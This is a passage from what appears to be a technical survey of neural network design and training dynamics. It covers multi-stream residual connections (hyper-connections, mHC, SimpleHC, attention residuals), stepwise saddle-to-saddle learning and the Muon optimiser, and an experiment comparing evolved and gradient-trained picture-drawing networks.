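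Pre-norm is still the safer choice for a deep network, because late layers that contribute little waste only part of the compute that a failed run would waste. Some models, such as Google's Gemma 2, normalise both the input and the output of each block, which limits the size of each update and keeps the direct path. Normalisation placement also changed how soon Singh and colleagues' small transformers grokked, so it can affect more than stability.

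### Several residual streams

An ordinary residual connection gives the output of every earlier block the same weight. Hyper-connections, which Defa Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, let the network learn those weights by keeping several residual streams, usually four. At each block, the network does three things:

1. Read: combine the streams into one input, u = Σ_i r_i x_i.
2. Mix: replace each stream with a combination of all the streams, Σ_j H_ij x_j.
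3. Write: add the block's output to each mixed stream with its own weight, w_i F(u).

The new stream i is therefore

x_i′ = Σ_j H_ij x_j + w_i F(u)

The reading weights r, the writing weights w and the mixing matrix H are partly learned constants and partly functions of the current input. The block still processes a single vector of the usual width, so the extra arithmetic is small, but moving four streams in and out of memory takes time.

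Mixing brings back the problem that residual connections solved. A signal that used to pass through unchanged now passes through a product of mixing matrices. If each matrix has a gain of 1.143, 60 of them amplify the signal 3,000 times.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, observed this at DeepSeek when they trained a language model with 27 billion parameters. At around step 12,000, the loss surged and the gradients became unstable. To find the cause, they multiplied the mixing matrices across layers, added up the absolute values in each row of the product, and took the largest sum. This sum, which measures how much the mixing could amplify a signal in the worst case, peaked at about 3,000.

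Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) make each mixing matrix doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and every row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is therefore a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot amplify the largest value. The column sums also keep the average over all streams the same. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both properties hold at any depth.

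To produce such a matrix, mHC makes all entries positive with an exponential, then alternately rescales the columns and the rows so that each sums to 1, 20 times in all. The result is only approximately doubly stochastic, so small errors build up over many layers, but the largest gain in the 27-billion-parameter model was only about 1.6.

### How mixing can erase differences between streams

A two-stream example shows what the constraint costs. Take the doubly stochastic matrix

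H = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.25, 0.75]]

Each stream keeps three quarters of its own value and takes a quarter of the other's. If the streams start at 10 and 2, and no block writes anything, repeated mixing gives:

| Layers | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 20 | 6.000004 | 5.999996 | 6 | 0.000008 |

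The average stays the same, but the difference halves at every layer. After 20 layers, the difference is about one millionth of its original size, so any information the network stored in it is practically lost.

Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, proved the general version. With doubly stochastic mixing, the average of the streams behaves exactly like an ordinary residual stream. The differences behave like a memory that fades at a rate set by the matrix's second singular value σ₂, which is the largest fraction of a difference that can survive one layer. For n streams,

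σ₂ ≤ 1 − n × (smallest entry of H)

In the example, this gives 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. With four streams and a smallest entry of only 0.02, at most 92% of a difference between streams survives each layer, and at most 8% survives 30 layers. The streams need not become identical, because blocks keep writing new differences. But information from an early block can reach a much later one only through the average of the streams, unless later blocks write it again.

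Permutations are the only matrices without negative entries that preserve every difference between streams, and they just relabel the streams. Li and colleagues point out that the combined mixing matrices DeepSeek published for spans of 30 or more layers were indeed almost uniform.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. *go-mHC* (2026) presents it as an advantage, because distant layers can learn their mixing matrices more independently. Sengupta, Wang and Brunswic (2026), in *JPmHC Dynamical Isometry via Orthogonal Hyper-Connections*, regard it as a loss of expressive power and use orthogonal matrices, such as rotations, instead. *oHC* (2026) also mixes streams with rotations. A rotation keeps the overall size of the streams constant, so it preserves differences without risking an explosion, but it may not preserve the average. For example, rotating the pair (1, 1) by 45 degrees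 gives (0, 1.41), which lowers the average from 1 to 0.71.

Trained networks can also avoid the loss by learning to mix their streams very little. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that doubly stochastic mixing matrices stay close to the identity matrix, which would leave every stream unchanged.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found both behaviours in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a released model with 43 layers and 284 billion parameters. Its mixing matrices differ from the identity by an average of 0.046 per entry in the first 22 layers and 0.009 in the last 21. If every matrix within each half were equally strong and spread its transfers evenly, about 0.3% of a difference between streams would survive the first half of the network and about 36% would survive the second. These figures are rough because real mixing is less even,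 but they suggest that the model mostly loses its earliest differences and keeps later ones much longer.

### Reading and writing without mixing

Constrained mixing may be unnecessary if it does little in half the network. Zhang, Qin and colleagues tested this in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (November 2026) by training versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different parts of the hyper-connections fixed or removed. They scored each version by its average over five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and Chinese.

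| Reading and writing | Mixing | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | None | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 | 52.5 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Learned | None | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Learned | Doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |

Learned reading and writing matched mHC without mixing. Unconstrained mixing also helped, with or without learned reading and writing, but it risks the amplification that DeepSeek encountered.

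The reason is that either method lets the network choose how much of each earlier output a later block receives. Without mixing, the weight on block k's output in block j's input is

c = Σ_i (block j's reading weight for stream i) × (block k's writing weight for stream i)

Suppose there are two streams and an early block writes only to stream 1. The streams carry each output forward unchanged, so a later block that reads streams 1 and 2 with weights 0.9 and 0.1 receives 0.9 of that output, and a block that reads only stream 2 receives none of it.

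The same reasoning explains why doubly stochastic mixing with fixed reading and writing brought no improvement. In that version, every block writes equally to all streams and reads their average. Mixing cannot change the average, so each block reads every earlier output with a weight of exactly 1, as in an ordinary residual network.

Reading and writing also both have to be learned. With writing fixed and no mixing, the loss went back to 1.678, and with reading fixed it was 1.676. If all streams start as copies and every block writes equally to them, they stay identical, so a block gains nothing by choosing between them when it reads.

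Zhang and colleagues' final design, SimpleHC, drops mixing and computes the reading and writing weights for four consecutive blocks at once, which reduces memory traffic. In their largest speed test, SimpleHC added 2.4% to training time, compared with about 7% for mHC. On a 30-billion-parameter model, both reached a loss of 1.561, against 1.579 for an ordinary residual stream. Average scores over 14 benchmarks were 63.1 for SimpleHC, 62.9 for mHC and 59.3 for the ordinary model.

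### What the streams contain

Several studies have removed parts of trained multi-stream models to find out what each stream does. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams, numbered 0 to 3. They set two streams to zero and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed, then restored one of the two and measured how much of that change this reversed.

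| Streams removed | Damage repaired by restoring one |
|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | Stream 0: 81%; stream 2: 75% |
| 1 and 3 | Stream 3: 82%; stream 1: 67% |
| 0 and 1 | Stream 0: 84%; stream 1: 59% |

Streams 0 and 2 could largely replace each other. Streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar representations by CKA, but stream 3 was the better substitute, a difference that a similarity score would not have shown. The percentages don't measure how much information each stream holds, because they are averages over layers and setting two streams to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

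In smaller models, layers can come to read from and write to mainly one stream. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found this in models with four streams that start as exact copies. The dominant stream's activations also grew much larger than the others'. When they extracted interpretable features from all the streams together, most of the features from layer 4 onwards were also strongest in that stream.

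Alimaskina and colleagues suggest that a stream's small early advantage reinforces itself. A stream that receives more of the blocks' outputs grows larger, so it contributes more to later inputs and has more influence on what the blocks learn. To counter this, they gave each initial copy its own learned scaling factors, which start close to 1. This made the streams' sizes more even and lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error equal to e raised to the loss, from 26.22 to 25.65 in their medium model.

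DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its streams more evenly. A typical block relies on about two of the four, and the dominant stream changes with depth. The streams start as copies but soon separate. Their cosine similarity averages 0.40 from layer 1 onwards, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the model without retraining it and measured perplexity on ordinary web text.

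| Change | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Keep each block's three largest reading weights | 2.4% |
| Keep each block's three largest writing weights | 2.7% |
| Keep each block's two largest reading weights | 12.1% |
| Keep each block's two largest writing weights | 14.0% |
| Remove mixing from layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| Remove mixing from layers 0–21 | 41.4% |
| Replace mixing in layers 0–21 with its average over many inputs | 0.2% |

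Perplexity does not capture all of the damage. Keeping only two writing weights reduced accuracy on a school mathematics test from 96% to 58%, but hardly changed the score on a broad knowledge test.

The 41% rise is compatible with the finding that mixing is unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues removed mixing from a model that had learned to depend on it, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained models without mixing from the start, and those models learned other ways to combine information. Researchers have to retrain without a component to find out whether an architecture needs it, because an ablation only shows what one trained network relies on.

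### Attending over earlier layers

Another way to choose among earlier outputs is to keep them separate and apply attention to them. In attention residuals (AttnRes), from the developers of the Kimi models, the input to block l is

Σ_i α_i v_i, with α_i = exp(q_l · k_i) / Σ_m exp(q_l · k_m)

Here v_i is the output of an earlier block i (or the original input, for i = 0), k_i is v_i after normalisation, and q_l is a learned query for block l. If three earlier outputs have scores q_l · k_i of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. An ordinary residual stream gives each a weight of 1.

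The attention weights over earlier outputs always sum to 1, so a block's input does not keep growing with depth, and a late block can retrieve an early output without much dilution. But the model has to store all the earlier outputs. A version that needs less memory adds up the outputs within groups of layers and attends over the sums.

Attention over layers also removes the guaranteed direct path. If a block's output has a weight of 0.01 in every later block, little gradient reaches it. Cheng and colleagues therefore run an ordinary residual path alongside the attention path and learn how to combine them. They cite a saving equivalent to about 25% of the training data from using AttnRes on a Kimi model with 48 billion parameters.

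The two ideas can also be combined. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) uses several streams and attends over earlier outputs separately within each one. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) keeps an ordinary residual stream and adds a fixed-size memory that each block can query for earlier outputs. This design had lower perplexity than pre-norm, mHC and AttnRes models at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

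These results support giving later layers more control over their inputs, but they don't yet show which method is best. Comparisons at 1.5 billion parameters may not hold for models hundreds of times larger, and a design that stores more outputs needs to be compared with alternatives at equal memory as well as equal compute.

### Smoother training and better results

A smoother training run is not in itself evidence of a better model. In DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter experiment, the ordinary residual model averaged 53.1 over eight benchmarks, the model with unconstrained hyper-connections 56.7, and the mHC model 57.6. The unconstrained model achieved about four fifths of the total gain despite its loss surge, so most of the improvement came from the richer connections. Stability added at most the remaining 0.9 points in this run, but it could matter far more in a longer one, where another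 surge might ruin the model.

Smoother training did not improve SimpleHC's results either. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the size of the gradient fluctuated over 1,000 steps in their 15-billion-parameter models. After warm-up, the largest standard deviation was 0.032 for SimpleHC, 0.206 for mHC and 0.248 for the version that only removes mixing. Their losses were 1.660, 1.659 and 1.660 respectively.

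Removing mixing may still provide a margin of safety. In a stress test, Zhang and colleagues trained 230-billion-parameter models at ten times the normal learning rate. The mHC model's gradient spiked to about 1.9 million, while the gradients of both designs without mixing stayed bounded. In one recorded case, the rows of a mixing matrix had sums of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 after 20 rounds of rescaling, so the matrix could still amplify signals.

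But that test combined great depth, many specialised sub-networks and an extreme learning rate. In one traced event, the abnormally large activations began inside a block, before mixing. The test is good evidence that the designs without mixing tolerate harsh conditions, but weaker evidence that mixing would destabilise an ordinary run.

None of these measurements shows that hyper-connections make representations more coherent. Distinct streams could each contain a copy of the same mechanism, like the duplicated adding network, and a single stream could hold well-separated mechanisms. Alimaskina and colleagues come closest to linking representations with performance, because their scaling factors both balanced the streams and improved perplexity. But the factors could have improved perplexity by making optimisation easier, and balance between streams is not the same as coherence. A direct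 test would be to train matched models with one stream and with four, then intervene on them to check whether each concept uses one mechanism.

### Which designs released models use

Pre-norm with a single residual stream is the long-standing default for language models, but several large models released in 2026 have moved to multiple streams, without agreeing on how to connect them. Zhao and colleagues list three designs:

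| Model | Residual design |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Four streams with doubly stochastic mixing (mHC) |
| Tencent's Hy4-preview | Four streams without mixing |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Four branches with gates that depend on the input |

Adoption shows that these designs can work at scale, but not that they caused the models' performance.

Independent tests suggest a smaller benefit from mHC than its developers' tests did. *Hyperloop Transformers* (Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim, 2026) used mHC as a baseline for a different architecture and compared it with ordinary transformers of the same depth and nearly the same parameter count.

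| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary perplexity | mHC perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 million | 12.5 billion | 14.65 | 14.55 |
| 240 million | 100 billion | 12.15 | 12.16 |
| 1 billion | 50 billion | 10.19 | 10.07 |
| 2 billion | 100 billion | 8.60 | 8.57 |

The improvement was 0.3% to 1.2% in three comparisons and disappeared when the smallest model trained for longer. DeepSeek reduced loss by 0.021, which lowers perplexity by about 2%. Its model was much larger and activated only some of its parameters for each token, so the benefit may depend on scale or on the rest of the architecture. Without DeepSeek's specialised code, models with mHC also processed 35% to 40% fewer tokens per second than the ordinary transformer.

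For a small or medium-sized model, a single pre-norm stream therefore remains a sensible choice. For a large one, four streams with learned reading and writing but no mixing have the best support so far. This design matched mHC's quality with less overhead, and it avoids amplifying signals or averaging away their differences.

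## Following the order in which a network learns

Stable training lets a network keep improving, but it does not determine what the network learns first. On some tasks the loss stays almost flat for a long time, drops quickly, and then levels off again. If each drop adds one piece to the solution, the network learns simple solutions before complex ones. This would be a source of simplicity bias separate from the one found in randomly drawn weights.

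### Why loss falls in steps

A two-layer linear network, which has no activation function, is enough to produce the steps. Suppose it has two independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct outputs are 3 times the first input and 1 times the second. The network then has two directions to learn, with input-output strengths of 3 and 1. For simplicity, give each direction its own hidden unit, with the same weight w going in and coming out. The network multiplies that input by w², and gradient descent with very small steps changes w at the rate

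dw/dt = w × (s − w²)

where s is the strength. The factor w causes the plateau. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both are tiny, neither moves much.

If both weights start at 0.01, they grow at first as 0.01 × e^(st). By this estimate, the strong direction's weights reach 1 at time ln(100)/3, or about 1.5, when the weak direction's weights are still about 0.05. The weak direction's weights follow at about 4.6. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli published the exact solution in 2014, and it gives these values:

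| Time | First multiplier (target 3) | Second multiplier (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.0007 | 4.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.002 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 2.53 | 0.005 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 2.97 | 0.015 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 4.6 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

If someone stopped training at time 3 because the loss had levelled off, the network would have learned almost nothing about the second input. Starting from weights of 0.0001 would double both learning times and lengthen the plateau between them.

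The plateaus occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. One has all weights at zero, and another has the first direction fully learned and the second at zero. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics because training moves from near one saddle point to near the next.

### Small networks inside large ones

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this account to other architectures. They measure simplicity by what they call effective width, the smallest number of units with which the same architecture could compute the network's current function. The meaning of "unit", and so of "simple", depends on the architecture:

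| Architecture | Unit | A simple function has |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear | Hidden neuron | Low rank (few independent directions) |
| Fully connected, ReLU | Hidden neuron | Few kinks, where the slope changes |
| Convolutional | Kernel (one set of shared weights) | Few kernels |
| Self-attention | Attention head | Few heads |

The argument begins with the solutions of narrow networks, which persist as saddle points of wider ones. Suppose a network with one ReLU unit, whose outgoing weight is 6, has reached its best solution, so its gradient is zero. If the unit is replaced with two copies whose outgoing weights are 2 and 4, the output stays the same. The gradient for each copy is equal to the original gradient or a fixed fraction of it, so it is also zero. Training the wider network can therefore stall at the narrow network's best solution, even though there is a spare unit.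 Adding a unit whose weights are all zero has the same effect. Under mild conditions these points are saddles rather than minima, so a small disturbance can start training again.

Some paths between these saddles keep the effective width small. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical for the rest of training. A ten-unit network with two groups of identical units can therefore compute only what a two-unit network could, unless something makes the units within a group differ. The weight settings with this property form an invariant manifold, so training that starts on it never leaves it. In ReLU networks, units with proportional weights also stay proportional.

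Finally, training leaves one saddle near a path with one more effective unit, stays close to that path until it approaches the next saddle, and slows down again. In the example, the effective width is roughly 0 on the first plateau, 1 on the second and 2 at the end.

### What separates the stages

Training stays close to such a path only if one direction or unit grows well before the rest. The data can cause this separation, as in the linear example. All the hidden units' weights turn towards the strongest direction, so the weight matrices have low rank. If the initial weights have size ε and the two largest strengths are s₁ and s₂, then by the time the first direction's weights reach about 1, the second's have a size of about

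ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

With ε = 0.01 and strengths of 3 and 1, this is 0.05. With strengths of 3 and 2.7, it is 0.63, so the two drops in loss would almost merge.

Differences in the initial weights can also cause the separation. Zhang, Saxe and Latham show this for linear self-attention, which is attention without the exponential. Each head's weights grow roughly in proportion to the square of their current size. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.005, and each grows at the rate dw/dt = w², the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second has only reached 0.0099. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the second would still be half the size of the first. In linear self-attention, one head therefore becomes large while the others remain near zero, which makes the weights sparse rather than low-rank.

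Different changes therefore shorten the plateaus in linear networks and in linear attention. In simulations by Zhang, Saxe and Latham, adding units to a linear network barely changed the loss curve, because all the units learn the same direction at the same time. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because with more random draws the largest starting values are closer together. Making all the strengths equal removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened them in linear attention.

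### What is proved, and when learning is smooth

The results on saddle points and paths are theorems that hold for all the layer types in the table, including layers inside deep networks. The account of how training proceeds is less certain. Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove the separation only for simplified equations that approximate the start of training in two-layer networks. Their argument that training then follows a path to the next saddle is heuristic, though simulations support it. The extension to deep networks is a conjecture. They also do not know whether their list of saddle points is complete, so a plateau in a real run does not prove that a narrower network could compute the same function.

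Rawal and DeWeese (2026) prove in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that, in deep networks with smooth activation functions, the length of the first plateau depends on how many of the early layers start with small weights. The total number of layers affects only constant factors. If r early layers start with weights of size ε, the length grows as log(1/ε) when r is 2 and as 1/ε^(r−2) when r is 3 or more. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau 1.5 times as long with two such layers, 10 times with three and 100 times with four. A long plateau can therefore come from the initialisation rather than from a hard task.

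Rawal and DeWeese also show that, in networks with a single output, several features can leave the first saddle together, so one drop in loss does not always mean that the network has learned one concept.

Learning can be smooth for several reasons:

- The initial weights are large and random in all directions, so training starts far from the paths.
- The activation function does not support the paths. In a tanh network, the early weights line up in one direction, but tanh units with proportional weights do not generally act as a single unit.
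- One unit is enough for the task, as in a linear network with a single output.
- Training starts near a path that already has as many effective units as the task needs.

In the last case, the loss falls quickly and smoothly even though the network learns features, so a smooth loss curve is not proof of lazy training.

A low effective width at the end of training also doesn't mean that a narrow network could have learned the task. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, studied the parity of k hidden bits among D inputs. A few units can represent the rule once the relevant bits are known, but the variety of units the network needs at the start to find those bits from gradients of a fixed precision grows roughly as D^(k−1). With three relevant bits, doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples this requirement. They define effective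 width as the number of independent directions needed to approximate the units' activations, so their figures are not comparable with those of Zhang, Saxe and Latham.

### A race between pathways

The wiring of a network can also affect which solution training reaches first. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses linear networks with gates that switch some connections on or off for each input. Suppose a network can receive a question as text, speech or an image, and can answer in several formats. Each input type has its own first layer, each output format has its own last layer, and the gates open only the two layers needed for the current input type and output format.

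The middle of the network can use one shared pathway for every route from input to output, or a separate pathway for each. Both fit the training data, but only the shared pathway works for a combination that never occurred in training, such as a spoken question with an answer in a format that the network has used only to answer text questions.

Gradient descent favours the shared pathway because a weight receives a gradient from every route that uses it. With 10 input types, 10 output formats and all 100 routes in the training data, the equations of Saxe and colleagues give these relative speeds for weights of equal size:

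| Pathway | Middle layer | First and last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each route | 1 | 1 |
| Shared by all routes | 100 | 10 |

Once the shared pathway fits the data, little error remains to train the separate ones. Saxe and colleagues call this a neural race. The shared adding network has the same advantage over the duplicated one.

In simulations with 10 input and 10 output types, the shared pathway reliably dominated only when training covered at least about 40% of the routes. The threshold was similar in experiments with transformed photographs and handwritten digits, which had up to 10,000 routes. The initial weights also had to be small. Networks with large initial weights fitted the routes they were trained on but failed on the others.

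This is good evidence that wiring can make a representation more coherent and thereby improve generalisation to new combinations. But Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand, and every route required the same underlying mapping. A network that has to learn its own gates, or whose routes require different mappings, might share less.

### The case that architecture matters little

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, propose that large, flexible networks follow similar dynamics whatever their architecture. They divide a network at some hidden layer into an encoder, which produces the representation, and a decoder, which turns it into an output. They then assume that training can adjust both parts freely.

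For any two inputs whose representations start close together, this assumption gives equations for three quantities: the distance between the representations, the distance between the outputs, and how well the difference between the outputs matches the correct difference. Architecture enters the equations only through two constants, which set how fast the encoder and decoder learn. If the initial weights are small, the final distance between the representations satisfies

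distance² = c × (distance between inputs) × (distance between correct outputs)

where c depends on the two learning speeds. Inputs that need the same output should therefore end up with the same representation, however different they look.

After van Rossem and Saxe fitted the two constants to each network, the equations closely matched how deep networks with various wiring patterns and activation functions trained on two examples. For 100 handwritten digits, the predicted and measured distances correlated at 0.70 after a correction for geometrically impossible predictions.

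The theory failed for a two-layer network on XOR, where the task is to report whether exactly one of two bits is on. The four possible inputs form two pairs with matching answers, so the theory predicts that the representations within each pair will merge. Both pairs merged in a 20-layer network, but only one did in the two-layer network. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute this to the smaller network's lack of flexibility. They also acknowledge that they have no clear way to extend the theory to large datasets, and that it leaves out the inductive biases of specific architectures.

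The two theories can be reconciled. In the neural race, the wiring determines which routes can share weights, while van Rossem and Saxe's equations apply when the wiring imposes no such constraint. Their results suggest that similar representations in two large networks may come from gradient descent, but they do not show that architecture has no effect on the order of learning. Their theory is fitted separately to each network on two examples, so it is little help in predicting which of many features a network learns first.

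### Muon can remove the stages

The theories described so far assume gradient descent. The optimiser Muon, which DeepSeek used for its V4 models, splits each weight matrix's update into a set of directions and takes a step of about the same size in each. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed Spectral GD, a simplified version that makes the steps exactly equal and has no momentum.

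In the linear example, Spectral GD increases each weight at the same constant speed until its direction is learned. If that speed is 1 per unit of time, the weak direction finishes at time 0.99, before the strong one at about 1.72, because its final weight is smaller. Spectral GD doesn't pass near the intermediate saddle, and there is no stage at which the network has learned only the strong direction. Dragutinović and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that in linear attention gradient descent learns the heads one at a time, while Spectral GD learns them all together.

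This also changed what networks learned from the same data. Dragutinović and colleagues repeated the routing task with seven input and seven output types and trained on 14 of the 49 routes. Networks trained with SGD learned a shared representation and were correct on all 49. Those trained with spectral GD fitted the 14 training routes perfectly but memorised them separately and failed on most of the others. SGD succeeded here with 29% of the routes, so the 40% threshold in the earlier experiments is not universal.

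They then tested the full Muon optimiser on a two-layer transformer that had to continue sequences of the numbers 1 to 8, arranged in a circle. The training sequences moved by +1, +2, +3, −1 or −3 at each step. The model trained with SGD handled steps of −2 almost as well as steps of +2, although it had never been trained on −2, while the model trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2.

Learning the strongest feature first can help or hurt, depending on what that feature is. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with an extra pixel whose position identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did and reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, Muon did better.

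Two later papers show that the result depends on how Muon is used. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, found that noise from small training batches can bring the stages back. If the gradients in two directions are 3 and 1, Spectral GD without noise takes a step of size 1 in each. When each gradient has noise with a standard deviation of 10, the noise often reverses a step, and the average steps shrink to about 0.24 and 0.08. Their ratio is again close to 3 to 1, so the stronger direction grows faster.

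Jacobs and Burkholz found signs of this in larger models too. In a vision transformer trained with Muon, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank, a measure of how many directions a matrix effectively uses. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6% at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3% when the learning rate rose with it. But small batches don't always restore the bias. The Spectral GD networks that memorised their routes had also trained on random batches.

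The other complication is that Muon equalises the steps only approximately, by applying a formula a few times. Long (2026), in *Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank*, studied a version in which each application multiplies very small steps by about 1.5. Five applications enlarge them only about 7.6 times, so a sufficiently weak direction still lags behind. Long proved that, under certain conditions, training a simple network bypasses the first saddle if the formula is applied enough times, and four applications were enough in one constructed example.

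The stagewise bias therefore depends on more than architecture. Architecture determines which simpler solutions exist as saddle points, while the data, initial weights, optimiser and batch noise determine whether training passes near them. Anyone claiming that an architecture learns simple functions first should report these settings and repeat the test with a second optimiser.

### What to log during training

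The total loss is not enough to detect stages, because many small steps at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, recorded the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 training runs, with language models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve:

loss(t) ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

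Here σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, τ is the time at the middle of the drop, and λ measures how sudden the drop is. The drop for a given token tended to come at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. Many tokens had their drop early and progressively fewer had it later, which made the total smooth.

These steps do not show that the models passed near saddle points. A model could also learn a pattern late because the pattern is rare in the data. An S-shaped curve can fit a gradual decline as well as a sudden one, so λ needs checking before a drop is called a step.

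Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped examples whose losses changed at similar times. They locate the start of a breakthrough by looking for the greatest acceleration. For a falling loss L, this means finding the checkpoint t with the largest value of

[L(t) − L(t + Δ)] − [L(t − Δ) − L(t)]

This is the drop in loss over the next interval minus the drop over the previous one. If the losses at six successive checkpoints are 3.0, 3.0, 2.9, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the largest value is 1.6, at the third checkpoint.

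One example may depend on several skills learned at different times. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split each example's change in loss among directions in weight space. To a first approximation, a direction's share is the slope of the loss along it times the distance the weights moved along it. In a model trained to add three-digit numbers, grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but only the split by direction also showed when the model learned to carry.

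A useful log for detecting stages would include:

- The loss on each example or token in a fixed validation sample, at closely spaced checkpoints. Early checkpoints should be the closest together, because many drops happen then.
- Accuracy on separate skills and on combinations left out of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends tests of single capabilities at every checkpoint, and warns that the absence of a bump in the total loss does not rule out a sudden change.
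- The singular values of each weight matrix, which measure its strength in each direction. If they rise one after another, the network may be adding directions in stages.
- The size of each neuron's, kernel's or head's weights. If a few units grow while the rest stay near zero, differences in initialisation are the more likely cause.
- The initial weight scale, optimiser, learning rate and batch size.

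If the stages repeat across random seeds, training a wider version from the same initial weight distribution can help identify their cause. In the two-layer networks that Zhang, Saxe and Latham studied, extra width shortened the plateaus caused by initialisation but had little effect on those caused by the data.

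## Checking whether a network reuses one mechanism or duplicates it

Researchers can tell from a training log when a network learns to add, but not whether it uses one mechanism for all addition problems or a separate one for each kind. To find out, they have to look inside the trained network, or change part of it and see what else changes. Kumar and colleagues did both with networks small enough to inspect completely.

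### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

In their terms, a representation is fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. An image generator would be entangled if the units that change a person's hair colour also changed the leaves in the background. A unified factored representation, their term for a coherent one, is neither fractured nor entangled.

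A network can have one fault without the other. The duplicated adding network is fractured because it has two units for one operation, but changing the physics unit doesn't affect calculus, so the network is not entangled.

The hypothesis is that networks trained towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tend to become fractured and entangled, even when their outputs are perfect. A few examples can illustrate this tendency but not establish it.

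### Networks that draw one picture

Each network in the experiment draws a single image. It receives a pixel's x and y coordinates, the pixel's distance from the centre and a constant, and it outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the image. Recording a hidden unit's activation at every pixel likewise produces a picture of everything that unit does.

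The units use several activation functions, including sine waves and a bell-shaped Gaussian. A Gaussian unit that receives only x gives the same output at x and −x, so its picture is symmetrical, and so are the pictures of later units that rely on it. Suppose a network has to draw eyes at x = −0.3 and x = 0.3. A unified network could draw an eye wherever the Gaussian unit has the value it takes at 0.3, and changing that value would move both eyes. A fractured network would have a separate mechanism for each eye, so changing one mechanism would affect only one eye.

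Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one or more parents from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made new networks from the parents by changing weights and occasionally adding units or connections. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue, and they didn't have to aim for a particular picture. Kumar and colleagues studied a skull, a butterfly and an apple from the site.

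NEAT produces irregular networks whose connections often skip layers. Kumar and colleagues converted each one into an ordinary layered network, a process they call layerisation:

1. Sort the units so that each comes after the units it depends on, and put units that can run in parallel in the same layer.
2. Where a connection skips layers, add units that copy the value unchanged until a later layer needs it.
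3. Keep the original weights and activation functions, and set all the unused connections to zero.

The converted network performs exactly the same computation as the evolved one. Kumar and colleagues then gave this layered architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the evolved network's image of a skull, and the two images looked identical.

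The hidden units of the two networks differed. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units drew the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Its hidden units produced only 24 distinct pictures, because many repeated pictures from earlier layers. In the trained network, most hidden units produced irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the skull became symmetrical only at the output.

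### Weight sweeps

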